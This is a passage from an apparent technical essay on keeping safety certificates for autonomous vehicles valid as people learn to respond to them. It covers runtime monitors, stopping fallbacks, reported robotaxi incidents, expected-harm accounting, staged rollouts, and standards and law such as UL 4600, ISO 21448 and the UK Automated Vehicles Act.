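In each round, the controller shows heads or tails. The participant sees the choice, then shows a side or sits the round out. The controller must keep matching the participant on both heads and tails, provided the participant keeps showing both. If the participant shows only tails and sometimes sits out, the theorem applies. The adaptive controller learns to show tails and so keeps matching the participant on tails, the half of its task that is possible.

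Now suppose the participant always shows the opposite side. If the controller shows heads forever, the participant shows only tails, which breaks the assumption about heads. If the controller keeps changing sides, the participant shows both and satisfies both assumptions. Which assumptions hold therefore depends on what the controller does, so there is no fixed set for the monitors to find.

The adaptive controller does worse against this participant than an ordinary controller does. An ordinary winning strategy shows heads until the participant does too. The participant never does, so the assumption fails, and the controller meets its specification only because of that failure. The adaptive controller switches to tails after seeing only tails for a while, and the participant then switches to heads. They keep switching this way forever, so both assumptions hold but no round ever matches,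 and the controller violates its specification.

On a street, the same dependence could trap a car in its fallback. Suppose pedestrians leave gaps for an assertive car but not for a patient one. After a few busy minutes without a gap, the car switches to its patient fallback. Pedestrians notice and stop leaving gaps, so the monitor's record appears to confirm that nobody on this street leaves them. The record is accurate, but it describes how people respond to the fallback.

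### Stopping in traffic

For most road vehicles, the last resort is to stop. A stationary car won't run anybody over, but the definition of S also requires it to stay safe whatever other people do next. If it stops in a traffic lane, somebody may drive into it or surround it, or a fire engine may need the space.

During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of intersections, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Floods also stopped robotaxis in November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one Waymo that stopped in a flooded crosswalk, forcing other cars to drive around it, and another that idled in the middle of a road and instructed its rider to stay inside. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* describes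 a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two stationary Waymos at an intersection before calling the police. In September 2026, an empty Waymo blocked an Austin fire engine trying to enter a hotel driveway, and a human supervisor had to intervene, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026). Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor contacted the state about Waymos that had worsened traffic on 4 July.

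Continuing to drive can be worse than stopping. Engadget reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. That November, a Waymo tried to go around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on a Bay Area freeway to clear debris, and the officers had to block it with their cars, according to Police1.

Even the company's staff may be unwilling to stop a car in traffic. In the Los Angeles Times' *Kids sit in windows as Waymo travels through Westside* (2026), a witness describes three boys sitting on the window ledges of a moving Waymo. When she phoned Waymo, an agent told her the company could stop the car if it determined there was a threat. As the car passed one intersection after another, she kept hearing that it was "not the right place to stop the car".

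These are press reports of single events, and several are based on one witness or video. They show that such stops happen, but not how often or how many caused no trouble.

### Setting off the fallback on purpose

People can also exploit a fallback once they know what triggers it. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a press report in which police and company officials described a man who boxed in the taxis and then threw eggs at them. Barmann reported a case of vandalism that left a passenger helpless inside. A human driver surrounded by attackers might edge forward or reverse out, but if a car always stops for people, they can control whether it moves.

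In the recurring example, a pedestrian who steps in front of the verified car faces an expected loss of only 0.1 units, so anyone who values trapping the car at more than that has a reason to do it. Standing in front of a car that has already stopped carries almost no expected loss.

Monitoring across encounters gives people another way to exploit the fallback. Three fast entries in a row can be enough to set off the sequential test, and the cars then slow from 10 m/s to 3 m/s on that street. Residents who want slower traffic could send three people running across the road while the cars are still far enough away to stop. The monitor would correctly detect that people had exceeded 1 m/s, but they would have run in order to trigger the fallback.

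Making the fallback less predictable would deter some of this, but a car that sometimes fails to stop for a person is unacceptable. Reducing what people gain from a stop, or punishing the abuse, is safer. Remote staff can shorten a blockage, and other cars can take a different route. Fines and prosecutions can outweigh the 0.1 units or the pleasure of throwing eggs, if the police catch enough offenders. Engineers can also give the car fallbacks other than stopping.

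*AutoAgent0* (2026) takes this last approach. It adds a supervisor that checks each path planned by a learned driving policy against fixed rules. If every plan fails, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses among 15 manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle in the next lane. The resulting path must satisfy the same rules before the car follows it. The table compares how this design and one that can only brake perform on simulated routes with many unusual hazards. Both supervised versions also correct some of the car's perception errors.

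| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes | Interventions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving policy alone | 0.445 | 63.4% | – |
| Supervisor that can only brake | 0.050 | 74.0% | 54.2 |
| Supervisor with recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% | 20.3 |

The manoeuvres get more cars through than braking does, but cause nearly three times as many collisions. They probably work better around roadworks than around a person who wants to block the car, since the person can move sideways with it.

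The simulation also paused while the model chose a manoeuvre, which typically took about 4.2 s. A real car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 42 m in that time, almost three times its stopping distance. This delay counts towards δ in the switching rule, so the car would have to brake before choosing a manoeuvre.

### How often supervisors intervene

The braking supervisor in *AutoAgent0* intervened about once every 18 m, though on routes selected for their difficulty. By contrast, Li and colleagues built a Simplex switch that would take over if the driving model's plan pointed the wrong way before a turn or if the car was stuck, but it never activated in 96 simulated runs. With 95% confidence, that result rules out only activation rates above about 3% per run, and the runs never tested the handover.

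The supervisor still affected the driving because it always limited steering and throttle. When the researchers gave the driving model better descriptions of hazards, it steered more sharply to avoid them. The limits cut these manoeuvres short, and the driving score fell from 40.5 to 35.7.

Li and colleagues also tried a simpler supervisor that braked hard whenever a collision was less than two seconds away at current speeds. Frequent false alarms made the car stop and start until it ran out of time, and the driving score fell by 32%. The car's safety record also got worse, with more penalties for infractions.

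A supervisor can also intervene at the wrong moments. Tsai and Hariri fed a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as one to skip a required checkpoint. A Simplex supervisor that checked for collisions intervened 1.4 times per run on average, but the car completed its mission in 44% of runs with or without it, because most of the bad commands posed no immediate danger. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission intervened 5.4 times per run and raised the success rate to 73%. Such a monitor could also reject a command to stop in a place the car could not leave.

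None of these studies included road users who learn from one run to the next, so their results don't show how well the fallbacks work when people try to exploit them.

The last resort in these systems also has less assurance than the theory requires. Simplex depends on a verified baseline, but Li and colleagues used the simulator's rule-based driver, which can access the true state of every road user. They describe their supervisor as a heuristic filter. In *AutoAgent0*, the car brakes when no path has passed the check, and the braking doesn't have to pass it either. Braking is still sensible then, because an impact at 7 m/s is less dangerous than one at 10 m/s, but it can't count as a return to safety in a certificate.

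## Keeping a certificate valid as people learn

A proof, a monitor and a fallback each cover only part of a car's time on the road. To certify the car for a year, engineers have to add up the possible harm in every phase, including the time between when people stop behaving as assumed and when the car responds. They also have to decide what ends the certificate, because people keep learning about the car after the engineers finish their calculations.

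### Adding up the harm

Let N₁ be the expected number of encounters with pedestrians while the behavioural assumption holds, N₂ the number between its failure and the switch to the fallback, and N₃ the number after the switch. The expected harm over the whole period is at most

ε₁N₁ + ε₂N₂ + ε₃N₃,

where each ε is an upper limit on the expected harm per encounter in that phase. The car's certificate supplies ε₁, and a proof about the fallback should supply ε₃. The monitor keeps N₂ small. But the certificate doesn't apply once its assumption has failed, so engineers have to estimate ε₂ from how often people break the assumption and how often that hurts somebody.

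Take the assumption that at most 1% of standing pedestrians enter the lane faster than 1 m/s, and suppose the true rate rises to 5%. The sequential test, which bets against the assumption at every encounter, needs about 110 encounters to raise an alarm, so 5 or 6 fast entries happen first. If one fast entry in 1,000 injures somebody, the middle term is

110 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0055,

or about 0.006 expected injuries per alarm.

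The 1 in 1,000 is the least reliable of these numbers. In the earlier example of runners who set off at random moments, 11.5% of fast entries end in a collision, which raises the middle term to about 0.6. If the runners always set off when the car can neither stop nor clear their path, every fast entry ends in a collision and the middle term is 5 or 6. The test only counts fast entries, so it can't detect a change in their timing.

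The delay before the alarm also depends on how long the monitor has been running. The next table follows a fleet through a year of 100,000 encounters, in which people change their behaviour after the first 60,000. The monitor starts a new test every 100 encounters and gives each test a higher alarm threshold than the last, so after 60,000 encounters it needs about 420 more to detect the change. After the alarm, the cars slow to 3 m/s, and one fast entry in 10,000 causes an injury.

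| Phase | Encounters | Share of fast entries | Injuries per fast entry | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds | 60,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Assumption has failed, no alarm yet | 420 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Fallback in use | 39,580 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.20 |

The total is 0.82 expected injuries, compared with 2.6 if the cars had kept their normal speed all year. This reduction depends heavily on restarting the test. A single test running since the first encounter would take about 36,000 encounters after the change to raise an alarm. The middle term would then be 1.8, and the switch would come too late to prevent many injuries.

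The last row holds only if people treat the slower car as they treated the faster one. If 20% of them enter fast in front of a car doing 3 m/s, the expected injuries in that phase rise to 0.79, more than in the first phase. A fallback that runs for months therefore needs its own evidence about how people respond to it.

### Pooling a fleet's data

Suppose 100 cars each meet 20 pedestrians a day, and 5% of those pedestrians enter fast. If every car runs its own test and slows only itself, the fleet goes through about 550 fast entries before all the cars have slowed, with 0.55 expected injuries. If the cars pool their data and one alarm slows them all, the fleet needs only 110 encounters in total, which takes less than an hour and a half, and expected injuries fall back to 0.006. This requires the data to arrive promptly. If the cars uploaded only once a day, 2,000 encounters could pass before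 anyone checked the data, including 100 fast entries, with 0.1 expected injuries.

Pooling can also hide a change at one crossing. In the earlier example, one crossing has a tenth of the traffic and a 5% rate of fast entries, and the pooled test is not expected to fire. Over 100,000 encounters across all crossings, that crossing would have 500 fast entries and 0.5 expected injuries without an alarm. A separate test there would fire after about 8 fast entries, or 0.008 expected injuries.

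Dividing the data too finely makes each test slower. If each of 1,000 crossings has its own test, every test needs about 280 encounters to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1%. A crossing with 100 encounters a year would take almost three years to reach that number. Engineers can run both pooled and separate tests by giving half of the allowed false-alarm chance to the pooled test, which then needs about 130 encounters instead of 110.

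### What should end a certificate

The proof shows that the car is safe if people satisfy the assumption, and it stays valid until somebody changes the car. But the evidence that people satisfy the assumption can go out of date even if the car stays the same.

When engineers update the controller, they need a new proof, and the old recordings support the new controller only if the update is within the limits on policy steps. Engineers can't judge this by how much code has changed, because even a tiny drop in the failure rate can make stepping out worthwhile.

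An alarm should suspend the certificate for normal driving at once. Restoring it is harder, because the recordings made after the alarm show how people behave around the fallback controller. People who walk calmly past cars doing 3 m/s may behave differently when the cars go back to 10 m/s. The company has to reintroduce the faster controller gradually and measure again.

Wider deployment brings in people who were not in the recordings, and it gives everybody more practice with the car.

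A change in prices or rules can suddenly alter people's best reply. A fine worth 10 units deters pedestrians from stepping out in front of the verified car if the police impose it in 10% of cases, but not if they impose it in only 5%. California's move to electricity prices that vary by location changed what generators could earn from a given bid. Such changes are usually announced in advance, so engineers can repeat the best-reply test before the changes take effect.

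People act on what they believe about the car. Pedestrians expect to lose 49 units by stepping out if they assume the car fails to yield as often as human drivers do. If the company publishes the certified failure rate of 0.01% to reassure them, they learn that they would gain 0.9 units. Engineers should therefore run the best-reply test for pedestrians who know exactly how the controller behaves. Publicity can't undermine an assumption that passes this test. If the assumption fails, the certificate relies on people's ignorance and should be valid only for a short time.

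Slow learning may not coincide with any of these events, so a certificate also needs to expire, preferably after a set number of encounters. The test tuned to a 5% rate allows at most about 2.8 + 0.025n fast entries in n encounters without an alarm. If one in 1,000 fast entries injures somebody and the regulator accepts one expected injury per certificate, the certificate should expire after about 40,000 encounters. That limit holds even if people's conduct gets worse without setting off the alarm, as long as the chance of injury per fast entry doesn't rise.

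### A rollout as an experiment

A company that introduces its cars in stages can measure how people respond before most of the public encounters the cars. The response map then needs a second input, the share s of passing cars that are automated. A pilot measures R(C, s) at a small s, but certifying full deployment requires its value at a large s.

To find out whether the cars cause a change in behaviour, the company should choose the first districts at random, keep the software fixed during each stage, and record the same behaviour in districts that don't have the cars yet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in fast entries from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 encounters in each group, if the encounters are independent. They usually aren't, since a new school, for example, affects every encounter in its district, so comparing many districts is much more convincing than comparing two.

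Behaviour is far easier to measure than collisions. With 10,000 encounters, a company can estimate a 1% rate of fast entries to within about 0.2 percentage points. At one collision per million passes, it would expect 0.01 collisions in the same data. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, the UK Department for Transport decides against a numerical safety target, citing this shortage of data. It expects early deployments to be too small and too local to support statistically significant conclusions about such a target. The British government launched a pilot programme in May 2026 to gather evidence from real operations under controlled conditions, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*. Such a pilot could record how pedestrians and drivers respond even if no collisions occur.

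A small pilot can still miss adaptation completely. Suppose people change their habits after meeting an automated car 50 times, and a typical pedestrian passes 20 cars a day. If 1% of those cars are automated, reaching 50 meetings takes 250 days, so a six-month pilot ends too early. If 50% are automated, it takes five days.

The effect may also appear only at a high share. If pedestrians can't tell automated cars from others, they respond to the average failure rate on the street:

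q = 5% × (1 − s) + 0.01% × s.

Stepping out is worthwhile when q is below 0.1%, which requires s to be above about 98.2%. Perfectly rational pedestrians would not change their behaviour in pilots with s at 1%, 10% or even 90%, but nearly all of them would start stepping out once s passed that threshold. If the cars are easy to recognise, people can respond to them from the start. Repainting the cars to blend in would delay the response and make it more sudden.

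Some adaptation begins with one inventive person. If one pedestrian in 10,000 would discover a way to trap the car and post a video of it, a pilot among 2,000 people has an 18% chance of including such a person, while a city of 500,000 would have about 50.

Concentrating the cars in a few neighbourhoods gives residents more practice with them and raises the cars' share there, but it leaves fewer neighbourhoods to compare. A company can also brief some participants fully, or pay people to look for ways to exploit the car on a closed track. These two methods show what people could learn to do, but not how many would do it on the road.

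### What standards and law require after deployment

UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, calls for a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is still the most recent and covers interactions with people who aren't operating the vehicle. After deployment, companies use safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer be true. The share of fast entries would be a good indicator, as would the assumptions about road users in IEEE 2846. But UL says the standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk.

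ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the vehicle's design or performance is inadequate for the situation. ISO (2022) added a clause on the period after release, with topics to observe and a process for resolving problems, and gives field monitoring of incidents as an example. The scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse by other road users, and the definition of misuse includes overconfidence in the system as a possible cause. The standard excludes use intended to cause harm. A pedestrian who trusts the car too much arguably falls within the standard, but the man who trapped robotaxis to throw eggs at them probably doesn't. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

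These standards are voluntary, and binding rules are newer. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must monitor and report on their vehicles' performance after deployment. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that, in the draft, these reports covered critical and significant occurrences. A rise in fast entries from 1% to 5% might not count as such an occurrence until somebody was hurt. UN News expected the regulation to take effect within about a month, whereas the UK department, writing shortly before its adoption, expected early 2027.

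The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives a regulator broader powers. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, which the government judges for particular locations and circumstances. A designated company is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to that standard. If the vehicle no longer meets the standard in any place where it has permission to drive, the government can change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The government can also suspend the authorisation while it investigates a suspected failure. On a natural reading, a car could lose its authorisation because pedestrians had changed their behaviour, even if its software had stayed the same. The Act also requires the government to monitor the vehicles' general performance, publish a report every year and investigate incidents.

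This system isn't operating yet because the Act forbids authorisations until a statement of safety principles is in force. The consultation on the draft statement closed in September 2026. In October, the trade association techUK noted in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that Parliament still had to approve the final version. The association expected the remaining consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* outlines a regulator that would check compliance and investigate collisions and traffic offences. It also asks when a software change should require a new authorisation, but doesn't propose an answer.

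The Act's provisions on authorisation, monitoring and incidents don't require anyone to measure whether other road users have changed their behaviour. UN News' account of the global regulation, UL's list of topics and ISO's published outline don't mention such a duty either. Engineering guidance comes closer. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) describes monitoring as a way to check the assumptions in a safety case and find where they need remedial action. The University of York's *2.6.1 Monitoring RAS operation* advises developers to monitor any assumption that safety depends on if it may become invalid during operation. Its example is the minimum light a camera needs, but the advice applies equally to an assumption about how fast pedestrians walk.

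One respondent to the UK department's earlier call for evidence warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around automated vehicles that seemed too cautious. The department has not yet developed its monitoring framework, so it could still ask companies to report how people behave around their cars. In its draft principles, the department says self-driving vehicles should behave predictably so that other road users understand them. Predictable behaviour should prevent misunderstandings, but it will also help people learn how to take advantage of the vehicles.
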